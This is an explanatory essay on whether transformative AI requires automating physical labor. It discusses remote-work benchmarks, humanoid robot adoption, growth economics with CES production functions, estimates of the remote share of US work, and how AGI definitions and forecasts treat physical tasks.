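# Whether Transformative AI Requires Automating Physical Labor

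## The question and the economics it rests on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Any system with such an effect qualifies, whatever its design. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether AI could have this effect while people still did the physical work, such as building, cooking, nursing, repairing and hauling, that requires a person or machine to be present. The question now matters in practice because AI has improved very quickly at cognitive work, which produces information or decisions, while general-purpose robots that can do physical work remain rare.

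Researchers usually use remote work, which a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection, as a proxy for cognitive work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built one such measure, the Remote Labor Index, from 240 real projects by freelancers on the platform Upwork. The average project took a person 28.9 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5 percent of the projects. By the ranking of 10 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3 percent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

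That result comes from one model. The runner-up passed on about 21 percent, a score that also appears on Scale Labs' leaderboard. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking with the client or waiting months for a result, so passing 41 percent of its projects does not mean AI can do 41 percent of remote work. Tests on ordinary office tasks also give reason for caution. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models the regular tasks of their own employer, a research organisation, and the leading models scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the organisation's standard for an employee. Cognitive-only automation, the scenario in which AI can do all remote work while physical work still needs people, has therefore not arrived,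 though a partial version exists and is growing fast.

Factories have used single-purpose machines for decades but lack a general-purpose one, and humanoid robots are the most visible attempt to supply it. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Over 60 percent of them went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, or roughly 4,000 machines between them.

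TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), by contrast, gives about 19,100 shipments for the same months and assigns more than 70 percent of them to "industrial and commercial" uses. That broad category could easily include robots that firms rent out for shows or use to greet customers, so the two counts may conflict less than they seem to. The market research firm IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85 percent of humanoid deployments in 2025, which fits Counterpoint's breakdown better.

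Few humanoid robots are in steady jobs, and Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* attributes much of this to endurance. Engineers find it far easier to build a machine that does a task once than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, and a greasy kitchen or dusty factory makes it harder still. The article also gives reasons to expect quick change. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, and a general language model can now control a robot arm it was never designed for. Newman (2026) is more cautious in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. He points out that outsiders have no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try, so they must rely on demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts. This makes it hard for them to judge the length of the robotics lag, the time between automating most cognitive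 work and automating most physical work.

### Three claims inside one word

The claim that transformation "requires" physical automation could mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes defending different versions.

They could mean that AI should not be called "transformative" if it cannot fix a pipe or lift a patient, whatever else it does. This is a claim about what the word means, so economic evidence could not settle it. The claim is false if transformative AI is defined by its consequences, as it is above, although some definitions of AGI (artificial general intelligence) do include physical ability.

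They could instead be claiming that the economy cannot grow explosively as long as people do the physical work, no matter how much cognitive work machines do. This claim is empirical, and a decade of 25 percent growth with human builders and nurses would refute it.

Or they could be making a much weaker claim about timing, that transformation comes later if the robots come later. Someone can accept this and still reject the growth claim. How much it matters depends on the length of the delay, since three years would make little difference in economic history but fifty would span most people's working lives.

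### Explosive growth, levels and rates

Explosive growth means growth of world output about ten times faster than today's, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more, though writers set different thresholds. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count a year as explosive if world output, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. They compare with the earlier peak to exclude recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it rose to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36 percent, but the year wouldn't count as explosive because output would still be below its earlier peak.

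In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu instead require growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate for at least a decade. Ten years of 20 percent growth would meet this requirement but not Erdil and Besiroglu's, while a single year of 31 percent growth would meet theirs but not this one. Clancy calculates that a decade of 20 percent growth would equal about ninety years of growth at 2 percent, the annual rate at which income per person grew over the twentieth century.

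Besiroglu argues that such an acceleration is plausible because the Industrial Revolution sped growth up by a comparable factor, and several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. Clancy accepts both examples but replies that a sudden influx of intelligence drove neither. He also distinguishes transformative technology from explosive growth, noting that electricity, industrial chemistry and the computer each remade the material world while American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year.

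A further distinction causes a good deal of confusion when people skip it. A level effect is a one-time rise in output: the economy moves up a step and then carries on at its old pace. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the pace. Forecasts of what AI will do often come as a level ("output doubles"), and a level says nothing about the growth rate until someone adds how long the rise takes. If output ends up M times as large after T years, the average yearly growth rate is M^(1/T) − 1. Three sizes of rise over three lengths of time give:

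| Rise in output | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 percent | 3.4% a year | 1.7% a year | 0.6% a year |
| Doubling | 14.9% a year | 7.2% a year | 2.3% a year |
| Tenfold | 58.5% a year | 25.9% a year | 8.0% a year |

Over ten years, only the tenfold rise counts as explosive. A doubling would be extraordinary for a rich country but still well short of explosive. An 18 percent rise is less than 2 percent a year, about the usual growth rate in the United States. If it came on top of ordinary growth, it would nearly double the rate for that decade. Speed matters as much as size. If the doubling took only three years, growth would run at 26 percent a year and then drop back.

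A permanent increase in the growth rate adds little to output at first, but it eventually adds more than any one-time increase in output. If growth rises permanently from 2 percent to 3 percent, output after ten years is only 10 percent higher than it would have been. The gain takes about seventeen years to exceed a one-time increase of 18 percent, and output takes about seventy years to reach twice what it would have been.

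### Tasks, and how well one input stands in for another

Most of the economic argument uses a task model, in which output comes from many tasks and either labor (people) or capital (machines, software, buildings) does each one. Automation moves a task from labor to capital. The model suits the subject because machines rarely take over a whole occupation at once. In restaurant work, for example, they take over bookings before cooking.

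Clancy explains this in words, using a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Inventing new technology involves an enormous number of tasks, none of which can be skipped. In the example, machines take over half of them and do them extremely fast. If the people who used to do those tasks sit idle, progress does not speed up, because the other half takes as long as before. If they retrain, each remaining task has twice as many people working on it and takes half the time, so progress runs twice as fast.

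Clancy then supposes that automation is gradual. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks, which frees 1 percent of the workforce for the remaining tasks, but invention also gets harder, so every task needs 1 percent more hours. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 percent. This would explain how a century of automation could pass without visible acceleration. For growth to accelerate, an economy has to automate much faster than it has so far, or automate everything.

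That sketch assumes that the tasks cannot replace one another at all: a shortage of one holds up the whole. Real economies have more give. The usual way to put a number on the give is a production function, an equation that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* applies a standard one, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, to this question:

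Y = A[αR^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work done by people or AI systems, and N is the amount of work that must be done on site. The share parameter α, between 0 and 1, determines how heavily output depends on remote work. A is a technology multiplier, so the same work yields more output when A is higher. ρ measures how readily the two kinds of work can replace each other, and economists usually restate it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

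If remote work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to on-the-spot work, a business that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of remote to on-the-spot work by about σ percent, where σ is the elasticity. If σ is below 1, the response is weak and the two inputs are complements, meaning each is worth most when the other is plentiful. They are substitutes if σ is above 1, when the response is strong.

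Take a restaurant with three staff. One sits at a desk, planning menus, ordering supplies and taking bookings. The other two cook. Set α at one third and A at 1, and measure everything relative to today, so that R, N and Y all start at 1. Then AI makes desk work abundant while the two cooks stay as they are. Output becomes:

| Desk work (R) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
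| 4 | 1.33 | 1.59 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 21.5 | 1,156 |

With σ at 0.5, better planning helps at first by reducing waste and filling empty tables. But σ below 1 puts a cap on output, and once the cooks are working as fast as they can, the ten-thousandth menu plan adds next to nothing. Moving people into cooking still helps. If the desk worker learns to cook, N rises from 1 to 1.5, and with R at 100, output rises from 1.49 to 2.23.

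With σ at 2, desk work can readily substitute for cooking. The planner designs dishes that need half the handling, keeps every burner busy, and eventually sells recipes and online lessons to people who would otherwise have come in to eat, so output keeps rising. With σ above 1, the formula gives a positive output even with no cooks. That is absurd for a restaurant that sells dinners, but less absurd for a whole economy, where customers can shift their spending from things that need manual work to things that do not. The σ that matters for growth covers those shifts in spending as well as the techniques within any one kitchen, so examples from single trades cannot establish its value.

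The elasticity also determines each kind of work's share of income. In the restaurant with R at 100, desk work earns about half a percent of income if σ is 0.5, and 83 percent if σ is 2. Epoch AI gives historical examples of both a shrinking and a growing share. Agriculture made up most of output in many pre-industrial societies and is now 1 to 2 percent of it in the United States, after machines took over much of the work. In the Industrial Revolution, powered looms and spinning machines made textiles a larger part of the British economy.

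The function assumes that σ is constant, but the scenarios in dispute multiply R by a hundred or a thousand, far outside anything economists have observed. Clancy worries about growth models in general that a simplification that is harmless near historical experience may cause large errors far from it. Also, if A stays fixed, a one-time jump in R produces only a level effect, even with σ at 2. A growth effect requires the inputs to keep multiplying or A itself to rise faster, which is why so much depends on whether AI can speed up research.

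### Who thinks the lag binds

Körding and Marinescu, a neuroscientist and a labor economist at the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* that transformative AI does require automating physical labor. They treat intelligence and physical work as complements, so returns to extra intelligence flatten out while physical capacity grows slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks faster growth is "distinctly possible" but expects weak links, tasks that production cannot do without, to delay the large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. His example of a weak link is deciding which matrix to invert, a non-physical task that people still have to do even though computers invert matrices very quickly. Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent, even if AI could do most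 or all of what people do.

Epoch AI disagrees, arguing that σ is probably well above 1 and that on-the-spot work is unlikely to become a major bottleneck. Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, and expects difficulty in replacing human labor to delay that growth rather than block it. Jones and Besiroglu therefore disagree less than their tone suggests, since both are talking mainly about timing. Körding and Marinescu, who call the coming change "significant yet bounded", defend a position closer to the claim about growth.

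## Where cognitive work ends and physical work begins

Any estimate of how well cognitive work can replace physical work depends on how the two are defined, and researchers define them differently. Epoch AI separates remote work from on-site work. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, separate an "intelligence sector" from a "physical sector" and split some professions between the two.

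Four distinctions between kinds of work are easy to confuse. Work is remote or on-site depending on where people can do it. It is cognitive or manual depending on whether the worker mainly supplies thought or strength and dexterity. It is automatable if a machine can do it at a reasonable price, so more work becomes automatable as machines improve. Finally, customers may want a human to do some work even if a machine could do it perfectly.

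For a bookkeeper the distinctions roughly coincide. The work is remote, cognitive and increasingly automatable, and few clients care who does it. Other jobs are harder to place. In Epoch AI's analysis, Barnett used data on skilled and unskilled labor as a stand-in for remote and on-site work, arguing that remote work uses the brain rather than the muscles. But surgeons are among the most skilled workers, and they have to work on site.

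Machines have already taken over some physical work, and people may keep some cognitive work for decades. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give examples of past automation that include threshing grain and spot-welding cars as well as typing and booking travel. Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, which is physical, and negotiating a delicate business deal, which is cognitive. Kording and Marinescu estimate that computers had automated roughly 14 percent of intelligence work by 2018. Their estimate assumes that computers caused the entire fall in routine jobs as a share of all cognitive jobs, from 49 percent in 1976–1989 to about 35 percent.

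The consultancy McKinsey uses "agents" for machines that automate nonphysical work and "robots" for machines that automate physical work, whether or not the machines use AI. Its researchers estimate that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of US working hours (Fortune, 2025). That figure combines both kinds of work, so it does not show how much work is cognitive. It measures technical potential and is not a forecast of job losses.

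### Six jobs

The table applies the four distinctions to six jobs. The entries are rough judgements about the jobs as people do them today.

| Job | What is remote | Cognitive or manual | What machines can largely do | Do customers want a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Some consultations, planning | Both | Paperwork | Often, to explain risks and take responsibility |
| Kindergarten teacher | Lesson planning | Mostly cognitive | Lesson plans | Yes |
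| Trial lawyer | Research, drafting, some hearings | Cognitive | Much research and drafting | Yes, and courts expect one |
| Truck driver | Route planning | Both | Route planning, driving on a few routes | Rarely |
| Electrician | Quotes, circuit design | Both | Quotes | Rarely |
| Warehouse manager | Ordering, scheduling | Mostly cognitive | Much ordering and scheduling | Customers rarely do, though staff might |

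Kording and Marinescu's intelligence sector contains all work that someone could do virtually, without a body. Their physical sector contains all manual work, plus cognitive work that someone has to do in person or that produces something distinctive when done in person. They give surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as examples. Surgeons, trial lawyers and teachers do physical work in this sense for only part of the day, because tasks such as drafting a brief or planning a lesson belong to the intelligence sector.

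Each sector uses machines as well as people. *Intelligence saturation*, Kording's plain-language account of the model, classifies the software that optimises a production line as intelligence, and the robots and assembly equipment as physical. A car plant with no workers would still belong to the physical sector. Better robots could therefore reduce the work that needs people without shrinking the physical sector.

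Whether a job counts as remote or physical work also depends on the equipment on site. A surgeon who steers robotic arms from another city is working remotely, though a machine still has to cut and someone still has to prepare the patient. A truck driver could likewise steer from a desk. If AI could do all remote work, it could do this steering too. The amount of physical work it could do this way would then depend on how many remotely controlled machines there were and what they could do.

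Much of a warehouse manager's job can be done at a desk, but when a shelf collapses or a delivery arrives damaged, someone has to go and look. Cameras and sensors could replace much of this inspection, but only in warehouses that have them. Similarly, diagnosing an electrical fault in an old house may take more thought than fixing it, but nobody can see the wiring without opening the wall.

### When customers want a person

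An electrician's customer mostly wants the lights to work, so a robot that rewired the house safely would probably be good enough. But parents may want a kindergarten teacher to be an adult who knows their child, even if a machine could do the job. Jones and Tonetti include running a kindergarten classroom in their list of lasting human work, along with helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sports. Sport is the clearest case because spectators pay to watch people compete.

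Wanting a human to do a job is also different from wanting someone physically present. A human therapist can work by video call, for example, while a robot carer would be in the room without being human. This distinction matters for the robotics lag because better robots could end the need for people in work that only has to happen on site, but they wouldn't end demand for work done specifically by humans.

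Kording and Marinescu conclude that education has a physical component, citing research that found worse results in US school districts that taught online during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is good evidence that being in the room matters. But the pupils taught online still had human teachers, so the research doesn't show whether a capable machine in the room would do as well.

Preferences can also change once the alternative is cheap. Elevator operators and travel agents were once common, but most people now press the button or book the flight themselves. Choosing a kindergarten matters more to a parent than an elevator ride does to a passenger, so the cases are only partly comparable. But these examples suggest that customers who want a person today may not be willing to pay whatever a person costs in thirty years.

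### Counting the remote share

The best-known estimate of how much work people can do remotely comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of nearly 1,000 occupations. O*NET does not record whether people can do a job from home, so Dingel and Neiman looked for survey answers that would rule it out. They excluded an occupation if, for example, most of its workers were outdoors every day, its workers used email less than once a month on average, or repairing equipment was an important part of the job.

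Dingel and Neiman (2020) concluded that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for about 46 percent of wages. This implies that they paid about 45 percent more, on average, than other jobs.

Barnett also used O*NET but, following the task model, looked at tasks instead of whole occupations. He had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, label every task as remote or not, then checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled about 34 percent of tasks as remote. But only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18 percent had all of their top three.

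The 34 and 13 percent figures are compatible because most jobs mix remote and on-site tasks. If each top task independently had a 34 percent chance of being remote, all five would be remote in 0.34⁵, or about 0.5 percent, of occupations. If every occupation were either wholly remote or wholly on-site, the share would be 34 percent. The actual share, 13 percent, is between the two. Assuming that occupations have similar numbers of tasks, this 13 percent of occupations can account for at most 13 of the 34 percentage points. The remaining points, at least 21 and so well over half of all remote tasks, belong to occupations with at least one on-site task among their top five.

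The gap between Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent and Barnett's 13 percent is harder to explain. Barnett suggests that it comes from the studies' different purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue from home in an emergency, when people accepted substitutes they might otherwise have refused, such as a video call with a doctor. Barnett wanted to know which tasks an AI agent controlling a computer might soon take over, which is a stricter test.

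Dingel and Neiman counted an occupation as remote unless something ruled it out, while Barnett's 13 percent includes an occupation only if all five top tasks pass. A trial lawyer works indoors, uses email and repairs nothing, so the job could easily pass Dingel and Neiman's test, but it would fail Barnett's if one of the five tasks involved appearing in court. The two figures also use different units, and a share of occupations gives a rare occupation the same weight as a common one, while a share of jobs weights each occupation by its number of jobs.

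Barnett also considers whether far more work could be done remotely than the labels suggest. Many people may go to the office only because it makes them slightly more productive. Kording and Marinescu cite an estimate that 60 percent of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic, which would fit this explanation. If that explanation is right, classifications based on how people normally work understate what they could do remotely if they had to.

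Newer measures allow an occupation to be partly remote. Valdes-Bobes, in *Data & Code*, describes an index, developed with Anna Lukianova in 2025, that estimates what fraction of the work in each of 873 occupations people can do remotely. A statistical model first predicts whether the fraction is zero, then estimates its size if it isn't. On this scale, a surgeon who plans operations at home can count as slightly remote. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes monthly figures on telework, which WFH.team reproduces by occupation and industry. These figures count people who telework rather than everyone who could, so they may fall when employers call staff back to the office, even if the work hasn't changed.

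### From jobs to GDP

Another way to estimate how much work is physical is to count manual work instead of on-site work. Kording and Marinescu found that manual occupations accounted for 44 percent of US employment in 2023 but only 30 percent of earnings. In their simulations, they set the physical share of workers at 29.6 percent, the proportion who need to use their feet or legs at work. They note that 34 percent of workers do no keyboarding, which gives a similar result.

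These figures probably understate the physical sector as Kording and Marinescu define it. Their table of manual occupations leaves out surgeons, nurses and teachers, whom it groups with other professionals, and cashiers, whom it counts under sales. If all healthcare practitioners and education workers were moved to the physical side, the non-physical share of earnings would fall from 70 to 54 percent. Moving all of them would go too far, since some work at screens all day, but the split depends heavily on how a few large professions are classified.

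The main US estimates compare as follows:

| Unit | What counts as remote or cognitive | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | All five top tasks are remote | 13% |
| Tasks | GPT-4o labelled the task remote | 34% |
| Jobs | Nothing in O*NET rules out working from home | 37% |
| Wages | Pay in those same jobs | 46% |
| Jobs | The occupation is not manual | 56% |
| Wages | Pay in occupations that are not manual | 70% |
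| GDP | Half of all labor income, by assumption | 33% |

The figures near the top of the table are the relevant ones for estimating how many people could lose their whole job to a remote AI worker. For economic growth, the value of the work matters more, so wages are a better guide than a count of jobs or tasks. Barnett nevertheless uses the 34 percent of tasks as the remote share of work when he estimates the effect on output. A task that fills most of a highly paid worker's week and one that takes a low-paid worker ten minutes can each be a single entry in O*NET, so the remote share of tasks may differ from the remote share of output.

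Labor receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI automates half of that, or one third of GDP. They chose the half for illustration and did not measure it. Dingel and Neiman's wage figure happens to support it, since 46 percent of two thirds is about 31 percent of GDP. Counting all pay outside manual occupations as cognitive would raise the share to nearly half of GDP. Moving healthcare and education to the physical side would bring it back down to about 36 percent.

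In this calculation, cognitive work earns about a third of GDP. Human physical work earns the rest of labor income, which is about another third. The remaining third goes to the owners of capital, which includes office buildings and software as well as trucks and factories.

### Outside the United States

*Who and how many can work from home* (Holgersen, Jia and Svenkerud, 2021) estimates that about 38 percent of jobs in Norway can be done from home, almost the same share as in the United States, even though the researchers used a different method. They had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read standard international descriptions of each occupation and judge whether someone could do the tasks from home. They then combined these answers with Norwegian employment statistics.

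The share of jobs that can be done from home is lower in poorer countries, partly because more people there farm or sell goods in person. The same occupation can also involve different tasks in different countries. A clerk whose office keeps paper files can't take the work home as easily as one whose files are online. Applying American job descriptions to other countries can therefore overstate how much of their work can be done remotely. *The distributional consequences of social distancing on poverty and labour income inequality*, a study of Latin America and the Caribbean, cites evidence of this from Gottlieb and colleagues, who used World Bank surveys of the tasks people did in ten developing economies. They found fewer jobs suitable for home working than the American O*NET data implied.

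Predictions of explosive growth are about world output, so American figures probably understate how much of the relevant work is physical. The understatement is smaller when work is measured by output rather than by jobs, because rich countries account for a much larger share of the world's output than of its workers.

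## How definitions of AGI and transformative AI treat physical work

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how much physical work the forecaster's definition requires. If an AI system could do every remote job but could not boil an egg, two people who agreed on all the facts about it might still disagree about whether it was AGI, because only one of them required AGI to do physical tasks.

The term "AGI" has been unclear about physical work since its first use. Mark Gubrud introduced it in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. This account comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine definitions of AGI and related ideas. Assembly-line work is part of industrial operations, but it is harder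 to say whether a task like tightening bolts needs "human intelligence".

### Definitions from AI developers and researchers

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter doesn't mention physical work, so whether the definition requires it depends on how one measures "most". Jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages, so a system that could do only those jobs would fall just short by that measure. A system that could do every non-manual job would meet the threshold, since those jobs account for 70 percent of wages.

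Morris and colleagues note that the Charter's wording might imply robotics, but they doubt that OpenAI meant it to, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since a company can stop a type of research for many reasons without changing its goal. OpenAI may never clarify the wording, since the new principles it published in 2026 put less weight on AGI than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

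"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of non-physical tasks they can handle. A "Competent AGI" must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues write that physical ability makes a system more general but "should not be considered a necessary prerequisite to achieving AGI". They also judge systems by their capabilities, whether or not anyone has put them to use, so a system could become a Competent AGI years before it changed the economy.

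A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), includes physical ability but gives it a small role. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties and proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on each. One faculty, "generation", covers everything a system produces, from text and speech to actions, including control of "a body or robotic actuators". Motor control is only one of many entries under generation, so if testers simply combined all the results within a faculty, a system that wrote and spoke very well might beat the median adult on generation without being able to move anything. The researchers leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of their detailed list, but acknowledge that all three could help a system that cooks or works in manufacturing.

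In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) exclude physical abilities such as motor skills and touch because they are interested in the mind and not in "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They count a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a "well-educated adult". They score systems on ten abilities, including mathematics, memory and visual processing, each worth 10 percent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

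The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities fit together. The theory's full list, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out, has sixteen broad abilities, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor ones. Leaving those three out was therefore a choice, not something the theory required.

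Gary Marcus, a co-author of the paper, had earlier suggested five tasks for judging whether a system is AGI. One was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which no system could do without a body. The paper's definition does not include this task.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. His *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with every means of acting available to a person working through a computer. It has no body, but it can "control existing physical tools, robots, or laboratory equipment through a computer". It can also direct people, order materials and, in theory, design robots for its own use. He repeated the description in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

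Amodei's definition requires more contact with the physical world than DeepMind's levels do, but much less than a competent cook has. The system must be able to operate existing machines, so how much physical work it could do depends on what others have built. Amodei accepts that the system may be limited by how quickly the physical world responds.

### Definitions by economic result

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), a study of growth and wages after AGI, assumes that AGI makes it possible to "perform all economically valuable work using compute" (computing power). This includes physical work such as wiring a house or turning a patient in bed. The paper's results about growth therefore apply to an economy in which all valuable physical work can already be automated, and they cannot show what would happen while robotics still lags behind other AI capabilities.

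Hendrycks and colleagues call something close to this "replacement AI". It does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, which makes human labor economically obsolete, and they say it includes physical tasks, "unlike AGI". They add that their AGI score does not directly predict automation. Restrepo's conclusions about AGI may not hold under their definition, because Restrepo uses the term for a very different kind of machine.

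Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, defined transformative AI by its effects rather than by listing abilities. In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, described it as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition neither requires nor excludes physical work. An AI without a body would qualify if it invented technologies that remade the economy, even if people built and installed them all. A system that could do all remote work might not qualify if a shortage of builders and technicians kept its effects small.

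Defining transformative AI by its consequences has the advantage of leaving open whether physical automation is necessary. The drawback is that nobody can test whether a new system meets the definition. Researchers can measure whether a model can do algebra or fold a shirt, but the Industrial Revolution took generations, and the scale of its effects became clear only afterwards.

### The definitions behind the forecasts

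Forecasts need definitions precise enough to settle who was right. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions that writers often quote together, one about the first "weakly general AI" and one about the first "general AI system".

An early version of Metaculus' weaker question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has four criteria, none of which involves a robot. A single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which it tries to convince judges that it is human. It must also score at least 90 percent on a test that uses common sense to work out what pronouns refer to, beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

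The stronger question does include a physical task. "When equipped with appropriate actuators", the system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. It must also pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields of expertise, and solve programming problems like those set in job interviews.

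A system could meet this robotics criterion while people still did nearly all the world's physical work. Model building needs fine handling and a long sequence of steps, but the parts come in a box and mistakes do little harm. The criterion also doesn't limit the robot's cost or require it to work for long periods without a fault.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions cover physical work and concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them.

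By contrast, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional only in occupations that are mainly non-physical. The definition therefore covers lawyers but not plumbers. Some jobs, such as kindergarten teacher or surgeon, could fall on either side, so whoever resolves the question has to decide whether they count.

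### Three imagined systems

Testing the same three systems against all these definitions shows how much the physical clauses affect which systems qualify. The first system does every remote job as well as the best people do, but controls no robots or other machines. The second is identical except that it also operates existing laboratory and factory machines. The third is a household robot that cooks, cleans, makes small repairs and holds an ordinary conversation, but is weak at science and programming.

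| Definition | Physical work | Remote worker, no robot | Remote worker running existing machines | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Left open | Depends on how one counts "most" | Same, with better odds | No |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Not required | Yes | Yes | Only if good at most other cognitive tasks |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Excluded | Yes | Yes | No |
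| "Powerful AI" (Amodei) | No body needed, but must be able to run machines | Yes, if it could run them once connected | Yes | No |
| Restrepo's AGI | Required | No | No | No |
| Open Philanthropy's transformative AI | Left to consequences | Depends on its effects | Depends on its effects | Depends on its effects |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Not required | Probably | Probably | Possibly |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One assembly task | Not until someone gives it a robot | Possibly | No |
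| AI Impacts, both questions | Required | No | No | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Excluded | Yes | Yes | No |

The entries assume that the remote worker meets the other conditions too, such as Amodei's requirement that millions of copies can run at once.

Almost all the definitions classify the first two systems the same way, although the second could run experiments and production lines that the first could only write about. The exceptions raise the question of what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI together with its built-in tools, and they admit that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends on the equipment around it. On that approach, connecting an unchanged model to a good robot arm could make it qualify as Metaculus's "general AI system". Amodei's wording mostly avoids this problem because it refers to an ability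 to control machines and doesn't require any particular machine to be attached.

The household robot does badly under nearly all of these definitions, even though it could take over work that the other two systems could not. Only the consequence-based definition gives it a clear way to qualify, and that depends on how many robots factories build and what they cost. Most of the definitions therefore treat physical skill, at best, as something to add once a system has mastered cognitive work.

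### What the physical clause does to forecast dates

The gap between the two Metaculus forecasts doesn't necessarily show the effect of the physical clause, or how long forecasters expect robots to lag behind cognitive AI. In one reading of Metaculus' question list, the median was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system, a gap of three years and two months. In another, from July 2026, the dates were August 2028 and October 2032, a gap of a little over four years.

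The gap of three or four years between the two questions may not be due to the model car alone, because the stronger question also has a harder Turing test, expert questions and programming problems. If these account for part of the gap, the physical requirement adds less than three or four years.

Other details, however, may delay the date for weakly general AI, in which case the gap understates the effect of the stronger question's requirements. The weaker question's SAT criterion allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, and a developer that trains on most of the public internet could easily break that limit. A system might then fail the criterion despite being far better at mathematics than the question demands. Someone also has to choose to teach a modern system a video game from 1984. The three or four years are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the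 clause's effect.

In the first reading, Metaculus's range for weakly general AI ends in November 2029, about two years after the median, while its range for the general AI system ends in October 2036, about six years after the median. Forecasters are much less sure how late the general AI system might arrive. This could be because some of them think robotics might take a long time, but doubts about any of the other criteria could have the same effect.

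A cleaner test would ask the same people the stronger question twice, with and without the model car requirement. Even then, the difference between their answers would only measure the delay until a robot could assemble one model, which could be much shorter than the robotics lag in the economy.

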